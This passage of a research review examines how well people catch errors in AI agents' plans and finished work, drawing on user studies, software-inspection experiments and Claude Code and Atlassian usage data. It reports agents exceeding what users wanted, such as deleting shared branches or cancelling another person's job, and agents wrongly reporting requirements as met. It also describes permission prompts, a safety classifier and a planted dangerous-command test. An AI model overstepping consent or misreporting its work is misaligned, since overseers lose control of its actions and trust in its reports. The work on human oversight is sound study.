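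Participants saw the plan together with a finished draft that followed it, errors included, so they had two chances to notice each one. The researchers counted their written feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error or correctly found none. In the raw figures, people were less accurate on the flawed plans than on the sound ones. However, in the paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants, accuracy was higher on the flawed plans, so it isn't clear how much harder they were to judge. The study mainly tested prompts that make reviewers think about a plan, and only 60 of the 214 participants worked without one. These tasks too came from the researchers, and feedback that the council minutes should have a different emphasis could not count as accurate.

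Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot with two grippers that moves balls between rooms. A formal planning language defines the starting position, the goal and the allowed moves, so each plan is provably right or wrong, with no question of what the user intended. Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners. One was a classical search program that was always right. The other three used GPT-4o, and half of their plans were wrong. One of the three gave only the plan, one added an explanation, and one let the participant choose a step from which the model would rewrite the plan.

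On average, people judged 1.52 out of 2 plans correctly with the plain GPT-4o planner and 1.76 with explanations, a statistically significant improvement. Their trust in the planner hardly changed. They trusted the classical program far more, rating it 5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for the plain GPT-4o planner. Participants rated their trust before learning whether the current plan was correct, but by a planner's second plan they knew whether its first had been correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that being correct matters more for trust than being able to explain.

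The improvement in accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the explanations contained the answer. The researchers wrote them by hand, stating whether each plan was right and, if not, where it failed, and participants read them before accepting or rejecting the plan. With the plain planner, participants learned the answer only after deciding. Even with the explanations, participants got about one judgement in eight wrong. An agent that has misread a request can't supply such an explanation, because it hasn't detected its mistake.

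The rewriting option gives a weak hint about what happens when a reviewer sends a plan back. Trust rose from 4.1 to 4.5 after the model rewrote its own plan, while accuracy was 1.38, lower than with the plain planner. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have checked the revised plan less critically because they assumed it had been corrected.

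### Checking work after the agent has finished

Most experiments on overseeing agents have people check the agent's work after it has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser. Magentic-UI drafts a plan that the user can edit, then carries out the plan and displays a running record of its actions with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

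In the first study, participants ran three assigned tasks at once and could edit the plan. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at ordering a pizza, five of ten at listing tuna recipes, and ten of twelve at working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated it. Three of the participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

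Participants didn't always act on problems they noticed. One saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or went back through the record only if something in the answer seemed odd. They found the record long and repetitive, especially when they returned to it after working on something else.

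The second study tested three shorter displays of finished runs: a flowchart of what the agent had done, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each display had its own tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of this spread. The checklist also took the longest to review.

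The reasons people gave are more useful for plan review than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps seemed reasonable or that they would have done the same. They scored lowest on wrong answers with the flowchart, which presented the steps most prominently. A plan consists entirely of proposed steps, and reviewers have no result to check them against. If sensible steps reassure people even when they can see the answer, a sensible plan probably reassures them at least as much.

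For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist and compared it with a version of the standard display. Twelve new participants judged answers, half of them wrong, from runs that used GPT-5. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 seconds with the standard display. With so few participants, the margin of error is wide enough that the true difference could be zero.

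The new interface did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Correct judgements rose from 73% to 77%, but the published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain came from right answers, two of which people had rejected with the old interface. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6).

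The checklist may explain the confidence. The researchers wrote its entries by hand from the agent's own account of the run, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. This is a warning for anyone who wants agents to list their assumptions in a plan. Participants liked the lists, and some used them to find errors, but the ticks in this study could be wrong, and participants caught no more wrong answers with the interface as a whole.

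People also often fail to fix defects in code written by agents. In October 2026, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) had 36 people build six small Python functions with an agent whose output the researchers controlled. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a stated requirement but passed the basic tests supplied. The instructions warned that those tests didn't cover everything. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

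In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the supplied tests, but they had difficulty checking the right thing. For example, one function added up a customer's charges but wrongly ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the defect, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero.

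Dissanayake and colleagues followed each case through these stages. In 40 of the 71 cases, people tested something specific to the task. In 35 they produced evidence that revealed the defect, in 30 they understood what it meant, and in 26 they fixed the defect. Two more were fixed in other ways. In most of the cases where a defect got through, the participant had not seen any sign of it. In the terms used earlier for plan review, more defects got through because people didn't look in the right place than because they looked there and failed to recognise the error. The comparison with plan review is limited because a programmer can run code on a test case, while a reviewer can only read a plan.

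Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People fixed 28% of the defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results from the first, but their confidence barely changed.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came right after a task where the agent's code failed its tests, people fixed 12 out of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 out of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so this evidence is suggestive at best. If the effect is real, it is a problem for reviewing a good agent's plans, because most plans will be fine and reviewers will rarely have seen a recent failure to keep them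 alert.

Two other studies help explain why an early mistake can survive a later check. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants overlooked an agent's first mistake because the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people reviewed finished runs either as a chat or as a workflow diagram. In one run, the agent read the reviews already in a spreadsheet but didn't use them to filter out old entries before adding more. This was hard to detect from the final output, but the diagram showed that the two steps weren't connected. A reviewer might also spot a missing connection like that in a plan. The diagram was less clearly helpful when the agent mistook a fictional place in a job applicant's CV for a real European one, an error that came from the document's content, not the order of the steps.

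### People's own tasks

The first Magentic-UI study came closest to testing people on their own intent, because each participant ran a task of their own choosing after the assigned ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't give an error count for those runs, but they report that participants often added personal preferences while the plan could still be changed. One who wanted restaurant recommendations would have liked the agent to ask about budget and diet first. Several changed their goal after seeing some results, for instance by adding dishes once the menu was on the screen.

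Changes like these make misread intent difficult to measure. A plan can match what a person wants when they approve it but not an hour later, even if the agent misread nothing. An answer key can also be too narrow. In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which ruled out the residents' price. For a museum whose prices were all on one page, it assumed that the family lived in the state. A real parent would know where the family lives, but the participants were calculating for a fictional family.

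Other studies draw on people's own tasks but don't test which mistakes they catch. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) is partly a survey that describes five types of agent failure, asks people whether they have experienced each one, and asks those who have to describe the latest occasion. The answers can show that misreadings happen in real work, but not how many a reviewer misses, since people can only report the failures they eventually noticed. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* plan together with their agents partly to keep the work close to what they intended, because an agent left alone often fills the gaps in a request wrongly. This is a reason to review plans, but it doesn't show how well the review works.

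In no known experiment did people give an agent their own request, review its plan before execution, and later establish whether the plan had matched what they wanted. No known experiment tests plan review with the newest models either. The plans in these experiments came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. The most recent model named in any of the studies is GPT-5, whose finished work people checked in the third Magentic-UI study. Better models could change the results in either direction. They probably write fewer plans with unworkable steps, so a larger share of the remaining errors may be misreadings of the request. But a reviewer who has approved twenty good plans in a row may read the next one less carefully.

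An experiment on whether agents misread people's intent would need to record what each participant wants before showing them the plan. Otherwise, if a participant read "delete after 90 days" in the plan and came to think it sensible, the experiment would count the agent as having understood them, even if they had originally wanted something else.

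## Experiments on people checking requirements and formal specifications

Software teams held inspections long before AI agents drafted specifications. In an inspection, several people read a requirements document and list its faults before anyone writes code. In experiments run since about 1990, teams of trained readers who had hours for the task usually found fewer than half of the known faults, so the difficulty people have reviewing agents' plans isn't specific to AI.

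### Ad hoc reading, checklists and scenarios

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, had 48 graduate students inspect two documents in teams of three. One was a 24-page description of a system that monitors the water level in a steam plant, with 42 known faults. The other was a 31-page description of a car's cruise control, with 26. The faults were either in the original documents or introduced by accident when the researchers adapted the format. Most of each document used SCR, a notation that sets out behaviour in tables. A row might state, for example, that when the system is operating and the water is above the upper limit, the alarm is on.

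The students first had two 75-minute lectures and a practice inspection. Each then read alone for up to two hours, and the team met for up to two more hours to agree on a list of faults. Ad hoc readers got only a classification of faults, such as missing functions and inconsistent information. Checklist readers also got detailed questions to ask about the document. The three scenario readers on a team each got a procedure for finding a different class of fault. For the accounts plan discussed earlier, a checklist might ask "Is any case missing?", while a scenario might have the reviewer write down every kind of account the company has and what the job does to each.

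Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers from Lucent Technologies (*Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*). The table gives the average share of known faults that a team found.

| Readers and document | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
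| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenarios did best in every row, and checklists never beat ad hoc reading. Oddly, the professionals found fewer faults than the students. But the professionals carried out only four inspections with each method, so a couple of weak teams could explain the difference.

According to Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, students who used a scenario to look for one class of fault found more faults of that class than students without one, and no fewer of the rest.

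On average, the team meetings produced no net gain in faults found. The professional teams found another 5.0% of the faults in their meetings, but left 6.7% that a member had already found off the team's list. Porter and Votta suggest that people forgot these faults or let their colleagues talk them out of reporting them.

Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, used the original researchers' materials but found no evidence that scenarios did better, though they agreed that meetings didn't help. In a related method, each reader takes the part of a user, a designer or a tester, on the theory that different roles notice different defects. Regnell, in *Are the Perspectives Really Different*, found no significant difference in the defects that the three roles covered. The findings on these methods may conflict partly because inspectors'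 results vary widely even when they use the same technique, a problem that Carver (2003) set out to study in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*. In experiments with a few dozen people, this variation can hide a real effect or produce a false one.

Asking reviewers to read an agent's plan for one specific thing is therefore worth trying, but it may not help. There is even less evidence for general checklists. That is a reason to expect only modest benefits from the checklists that Spec Kit generates for reviewers, although those are at least specific to the document under review.

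### Several teams reading one document

Adding readers is another way to find more faults. In the 1990 pilot study *N-Fold Inspection*, Martin and Tsai had ten teams independently inspect the same requirements for automating a railway. Each team found only a small part of the ten teams' combined total, and the teams' lists of faults overlapped little.

Nobody knew how many faults that document contained. For *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents* (1992), Schneider, Martin and Tsai therefore planted 99 faults in a railway requirements document and gave it to nine teams of three students. For *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi did the same with two much shorter documents, one for a costume shop and one for a missile launcher.

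| Readers | Document | Planted faults | Average for one team | All teams together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering students | Railway | 99 | 35% | 78% (nine teams) |
| Mostly final-year students | Costume shop, two pages | 18 | 39% | 83% (seven teams) |
| Mostly final-year students | Missile launcher, three pages | 17 | 36% | 76% (eight teams) |
| First-year students | Costume shop, two pages | 18 | 23% | 62% (eight teams) |
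| First-year students | Missile launcher, three pages | 17 | 20% | 59% (seven teams) |

Short documents were no easier to check than the long one. A team of three missed most of the planted faults in a two-page document. In the railway experiment, none of the 99 faults appeared on all nine lists. The inspection took 324 person-hours.

The gain from extra teams follows from simple probability. If one team finds a given fault with probability p, and the teams work independently, then n teams find it with probability

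1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.3, five teams find the fault 83% of the time. With p = 0.02, they find it 10% of the time.

Kantorowitz and colleagues built a model on this formula. They let p fall in a straight line from 0.9 for the easiest fault to zero, and assumed that final-year students would never find the hardest fifth of the faults, however many teams read the document. One team then finds an average of 0.8 × 0.9 / 2 = 0.36 of the faults, close to what they observed, and adding a second team raises the share to about 0.50. The model fits first-year students less well. It assumes they can find at most 0.6 of the faults, instead of 0.8, which gives 0.27 for one team, while the experiments gave 0.20 and 0.23.

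For plan review, the important part of the model is the share of faults that nobody finds. A misread request can easily be one of these, because nine colleagues who see only the plan are hardly more likely than one to notice that the administrator wanted the accounts disabled.

### From inspectors to requesters

The inspectors in these experiments had training, time set aside, colleagues, and instructions to look for faults, but they knew what the railway company wanted only from the document. The administrator reviewing the accounts plan knows their own intentions, but may have no training in reading plans, no colleague to ask, and two other agents waiting for answers.

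This makes the inspection figures a poor estimate of how often people catch misreadings of their own requests. Researchers could count a fault only if it was on their answer key, and the keys for planted faults listed things like missing functions and contradictory passages. A complete and consistent specification for the wrong railway would have counted as faultless. The figures are a better guide to how often people catch other errors in a draft, such as omissions and contradictions, though a requester working alone would probably find fewer of these than the students did.

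The effect of the shortage of time is less clear. Kantorowitz and colleagues gave one set of teams 20 minutes with the two-page costume shop document and another set 40 minutes, and both found roughly the same share of the faults. For a plan of that length, more time after one careful reading may add little. But OpenSpec's guide allows only two minutes for a plan, and reviewers do seem to find fewer defects when they hurry. The review by Porter, Siy and Votta describes an IBM study of 106 inspections of the same piece of code, in which inspections that covered fewer than 125 lines an hour found significantly more defects.

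Training may matter more. The same review reports that Rifkin and Deimel noticed that inspections had reduced the defects found in testing but had done little about those that customers reported. They suspected that reviewers had learned how to run an inspection but not how to read a program. One group of 30 to 35 professionals then took a day and a half of training in reading programs, and its customer-reported defects fell by 90%. Two groups without the training saw no change. This was a single group reviewing code, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about reviewing plans. The results before the training are more informative, because the teams had been removing many faults while missing the ones that their customers noticed.

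The inspection literature is also relevant to L, the cost of a late fix in the earlier condition for a worthwhile review. Kantorowitz and colleagues cite estimates that a requirements fault costs 10 times as much to correct during coding as during requirements analysis, and 100 to 200 times as much once the program is in use. Porter, Siy and Votta object to calculations that apply the highest cost to every fault an inspection finds, since testing would have caught some of those faults before release. Their objection is fair for a contradiction or an unworkable step, but weaker for a misread request, because the tests that an agent derives from the plan will pass. The estimates also date from when people rewrote code by hand, so the ratio for coding is probably too high now that an agent can redo a page in ten minutes.

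### Reading formal specifications

A formal specification uses a notation in which every statement has one exact meaning, so it can't be ambiguous in the way that "remove inactive accounts" is. Readers still have to work out what each statement permits, and people turn out to be bad at this.

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports the experiment closest to plan review. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes how things may change over time. For instance, G₀₋₂₀(d > 1) means that the distance d stays above 1 from time 0 to time 20, and F₀₋₂₀(at flag) means that the robot is at the flag at some moment in that span.

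The researchers had 62 people judge specifications for a blue team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots. A specification was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win. Suppose a specification contains only F₀₋₂₀(at flag) and F₀₋₂₀(at home). A robot that starts at home, goes to the flag and stays there satisfies both conditions without bringing the flag back, so the specification is invalid. Each participant judged 30 specifications and could answer that a specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans in which blue loses.

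Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward that answer. They judged valid specifications correctly more than half the time, but did so less than half the time for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Reviewers of an AI assistant's plans in the experiment by He and colleagues had a similar leaning, since most of them trusted the flawed plans.

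Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone reading the accounts plan could take the same shortcut. The administrator might think of an employee who left in March, see that the job would handle that account, and approve the rule without checking whom else it covers.

Participants saw specifications as raw formulas, indented English or decision trees, in random order. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols weren't the main problem, though people preferred the English version. The 13 participants who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind such notations, did somewhat better, but they were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not measurably harder, though even the longest had only 49 symbols.

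As in most of the experiments on plans, the researchers supplied the goal. Participants were also new to the game, whereas an administrator presumably knows their own company.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) works like STL without the clock times. G(request → F response) means that every request eventually gets a response. Without the F, the response has to come at the same moment as the request. Without the G, the rule applies only to the first moment. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman and colleagues (2022) studied students in formal methods classes and researchers who already knew LTL. People ignored an F or a G or added one by accident, and some misunderstood "until". Many of the errors came up when people translated English into LTL, but they tended to do well when translating LTL into English.

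That is slightly encouraging for reviewing a formula written by an agent, since the reviewer has the easier direction. But a reader can translate a formula correctly and still miss what it rules out. In another part of the study, participants judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers, right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every comparison except one, which covered the sequences in one round that broke the formula.

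Older studies used Z, a language that describes an operation by comparing the state before and after it. For example, the line accounts′ = accounts ∖ {a?} means that the new set of accounts is the old set without account a. Siu and colleagues summarise experiments in which Vinter and colleagues gave Z specifications to computer scientists trained in the language. These readers often fell back on everyday habits of reasoning when a specification mentioned things from the real world. Short courses helped them read the notation but not interpret it correctly. Years of experience were the best predictor of accuracy. In a later study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students on a specification course were right about the symbols 89% of the time but about incomplete operations only 63%.

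Few people who recommend formal notations have checked whether others can read them. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that claimed temporal logic is interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

Language models can now draft such formulas from plain sentences, so more people may have to approve a specification in a notation they would never write themselves. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes an agent that clarifies requirements as it turns them into STL. Asking clarifying questions is a sensible way to involve users, who can answer in ordinary language before there is a formula to misread. Someone still has to judge the finished formula, and the capture-the-flag results suggest that a line-by-line English translation won't solve that problem. A looser summary would be easier to read, but if the agent misread the request, its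 summary could sound right while the formula means something else.

### Requirements or ideas

One step in the lock-in argument is that people are slower to question a statement once it is labelled a "requirement". Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve (2014) tested something close to this in *Requirements Fixation*. They asked 42 people for design concepts based on a list of things a piece of software might do. The items were labelled "requirements" for one group and "ideas" for the other. Judges found the designs from the requirements group significantly less original.

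In *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (2019), Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph reported a second experiment with 34 people and also looked at requirements with priorities attached. Across the two experiments, people who worked from requirements, with or without priorities, produced designs that were less original on average but more practical. In *How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering* (2021), Mohanani and colleagues investigated why by recording 21 pairs of designers as they talked through a design. The pairs tended to accept the listed requirements and priorities and to reject newer ideas of their own.

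So the label alone can change what people do with the same content. This matters for agents' drafts because tools often word the agent's guesses as requirements. In Kiro, a line the agent made up has the same "the system shall" wording as a line the user insisted on.

The experiments do not yet show lock-in. The participants were not checking a list for mistakes, and an unoriginal design isn't an error. If the requirements are right, a designer who sticks to them is doing the job, which may be why some designs were more practical. The participants also hadn't made the original request, so they were more like a contractor who receives the approved accounts plan and has to build it. A contractor who reads "the system shall delete" may well build exactly that, but would have called to check if the plan had said "idea: delete them?" The administrator, who remembers wanting the accounts disabled,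 has more reason to object to either wording.

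## Usage data on plan approval and rejection

Nearly all the requests in the experiments described so far came from researchers. Usage data cover people reviewing plans for their own work, but companies publish little usage data. The main source is Anthropic's August 2026 product announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

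Hyrax, a company that sells automated code review, infers in its blog post *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) that "developers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts reflexively." Anthropic has tested the claim about prompts, but the claim about plans is based on one sentence in Anthropic's announcement, where the company doesn't define a rejection or say how many plans it counted or over what period.

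### A test of the permission prompts

A 97% approval rate can be consistent with careful review, since a careful reader would approve 97 commands out of 100 if 97 were harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. By June 2026, about half of active terminal users had also written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

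To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the classifier let through, so using both would have caught 943.

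Testers also became less watchful. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may occur because people who read slowly answer fewer prompts, so fewer of them reach 50.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Some people occasionally refuse a prompt for no particular reason, which may explain a few of the 143 refusals.

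Anthropic was arguing for fewer prompts, and the 39% figure supported its argument as a sign that users are still attentive when a question matters. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe. But he wanted more independent confirmation of another claim in the announcement, that auto mode resists hostile instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

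No known study has planted a bad plan in a working session in the same way. The closest comparison is an experiment by He and colleagues, in which participants who couldn't edit plans distrusted the flawed ones about 13% of the time. The similarity to the 13.6% figure for commands is partly a coincidence, because the flaws in the plans were subtle and the commands were blatant. Still, people also did badly at catching planted faults in plans, which is a reason to doubt that the 39% comes from careful reading.

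### What a 39% rejection rate can mean

A user who rejects a plan in Claude Code picks "No, keep planning" and, according to Anthropic, tells the agent what to change. An administrator would choose that answer after noticing that the agent is about to delete accounts instead of disabling them, but also to add a backup step to a plan they like. If the administrator instead opens the plan in a text editor, changes "delete" to "disable" and then approves it, the decision probably counts as an approval, even though the administrator caught the misreading.

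The rate also depends on what Anthropic counted. Its wording suggests that each draft counts separately, so a task that goes through three drafts adds two rejections and one approval. If users reject a share r of all drafts, and every task ends in an approval, the average number of rejections per task is

r / (1 − r).

For r = 0.39 this is 0.64, so 100 tasks produce 64 rejections. These could come from 64 tasks with one rejection each, or from 16 tasks with four each, perhaps because a few demanding users kept sending plans back. In the second case, the other 84 tasks go ahead on the first draft, but the rejection rate is still 39%.

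Even a rejection rate for first drafts alone wouldn't show how many misreadings reviewers approved. If 20 of 100 plans misread the request, as in the earlier invented example, all three rows below give a rejection rate of 39%.

| What reviewers do | Misread plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Misread plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice every misreading, and send back some sound plans | 20 of 20 | 19 of 80 | 0 |
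| Reject plans for reasons unrelated to misreading | 8 of 20 | 31 of 80 | 12 |
| Object to thin plans, when the misread ones look thorough | 5 of 20 | 34 of 80 | 15 |

A misreading can also remain after a reviewer rejects a plan. If the administrator asks only for a backup step, the next draft will probably still delete the accounts.

Claude Code doesn't normally start in plan mode, so most of the people behind the 39% figure had presumably chosen to see a plan. People who switch it on expect to read a plan, and they may use it mainly for difficult tasks, where a first draft is more likely to need changes. The rate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a company required a plan for every task.

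*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers objections to coding agents' work in general. It draws on almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The figure is approximate because a language model did the labelling and these developers are early adopters. It also includes complaints that the code didn't run, which don't apply to plans.

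Still, 39% looks fairly ordinary by comparison. Users seem to make corrections often when an agent shows them substantial work, and a plan may be just one example. The 3% rate for single commands stands out, and much of that gap could exist because people have less to disagree with in a routine command.

### Interruptions, and questions from the agent

Anthropic could learn more about why users reject plans by classifying what they type after "No, keep planning." *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports a similar exercise for interruptions, in which Claude classified a sample of 500,000 occasions when users stopped Claude Code while it was working. In 32% of them, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. The 32% includes both misread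 requests and technical errors, but a similar breakdown for rejected plans would at least separate corrections from changes of mind.

The same study followed how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.

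Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic mentions. At the time, Claude Code's default settings required new users to approve each action, so part of the rise in automatic approval may be users discovering the setting that allows it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. And a user who doesn't interrupt may be watching closely or may be away from the computer.

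The plan matters more to these users than to a beginner who approves each edit. It is unclear whether they also read it more closely. The rise in interruptions doesn't settle this, since a person may skim a plan because they expect to step in later.

An agent can also prevent a misreading by asking questions. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped by itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be asking at the right moments, and that plan mode may have affected the results.

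Baumann and colleagues found fewer questions. In their data, Claude Code asked for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, while users interrupted it more often, in 3.5% to 5.2%. The two studies cover different people and mostly different months, and either difference could explain the conflict. In both, the agent asked nothing in most turns, so it probably guessed at the meaning of many ambiguous requests when writing the plan or the code.

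*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post written before the August announcement, describes two guesses of this kind from the company's own records. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code repository), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job," and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

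The same post reports that Anthropic ran the auto mode classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or a proposed set of changes to shared code) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The problem also applies to plans, because an approved plan contains much more text than a short request for an agent or classifier to interpret as permission.

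Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

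That leaves about 30% of planning decisions with the agent, which can misread what someone wants when it makes them. The split is imprecise, because a decision that Claude proposes in a plan and the user approves could reasonably count as Claude's or the user's. If the administrator approves a plan without reading the line "delete after 90 days", for example, it would be odd to call that the administrator's decision. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, compared with about 8 when the user kept control of the execution. People who leave the planning to the agent therefore also tend to see its work less often.

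### What became of approved plans at Atlassian

Anthropic hasn't published data on what happens after users approve a plan, but the software company Atlassian has for an older agent called HULA. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes two months of use inside the company in 2024. An engineer chose an issue, a task description in Atlassian's Jira software, and HULA drafted a plan listing which files to change and how. The engineer could edit the plan or have HULA redo it before approving it. HULA ran on GPT-4, so the quality of its work is weak evidence about current agents.

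| Stage | Issues | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Engineers merged the changes | 56 | 59% |

Atlassian counted issues, so an engineer who had HULA redo a plan three times and then approved it added one approval and no rejections. Its higher approval rate therefore doesn't show that its engineers were easier to please than Claude Code's users, who approve 61% of plans. The 94 plans without approval aren't all rejections, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted anyone who didn't go on to the next step as dropping out, which would include people who got distracted or were just trying the tool.

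About one approved plan in eight led to merged code. Most of the drop-off came after HULA had written the code, when engineers opened a pull request for only a quarter of the issues. The plans for the other issues weren't necessarily wrong, since GPT-4 could easily have written bad code from a good plan. Engineers could also copy the code into their own branch and continue there.

Other results in the same paper suggest that engineers approved plans they had doubts about. All 109 survey respondents had taken at least one issue as far as generated code, so they must have approved a plan. Yet only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the issue accurately, and only 36% agreed that the changes matched how they would have done the work themselves. The researchers reported little outright disagreement, so many of the others were probably neutral.

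A separate test suggests that the plans may have left out many of the files that needed changing. When HULA ran without human help on 369 issues that Atlassian's engineers had already completed, it found on average only 30% of the necessary files, compared with 86% on a public set of programming tasks with longer descriptions. In the survey, 71% of respondents agreed that the files HULA chose were relevant to the issue. The two results are compatible because every file on a list can be relevant even if most of the necessary ones are missing. Engineers in the live deployment could add missing files before approving a plan, but nobody reports how often they did.

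Approving a doubtful plan may still have been sensible, because HULA could write the code quickly and an engineer could throw it away.

Fourteen survey responses mentioned problems with the workflow, particularly with returning to an earlier stage or changing what HULA had produced there. Some engineers asked to be able to move between planning and coding, especially when a change was partly right. The tool's design created a mild form of lock-in, because an engineer who discovered from the code that the plan was wrong had trouble correcting it, even though nobody was defending it.

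### Other deployments

Newer figures from companies mostly describe finished work. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes an agent at Meta that repairs code after a test fails. Over three months, the agent published nearly 1,600 changes, and engineers accepted 25.5% of them. Acceptance of code, like approval of plans, doesn't show how carefully people reviewed it. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote almost everything, compared with 56% where people and agents shared the writing, and they note that the difference could reflect better code or less scrutiny.

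The software company Zup has an internal coding agent that is closer to the tools discussed here. According to *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026), developers began by confirming every edit and command, then gradually let the agent run by itself as their confidence grew, which matches the trend in Anthropic's data. The agent also has a planning mode in which users can change or reject a plan before it acts, but the paper doesn't test how well users read these plans.

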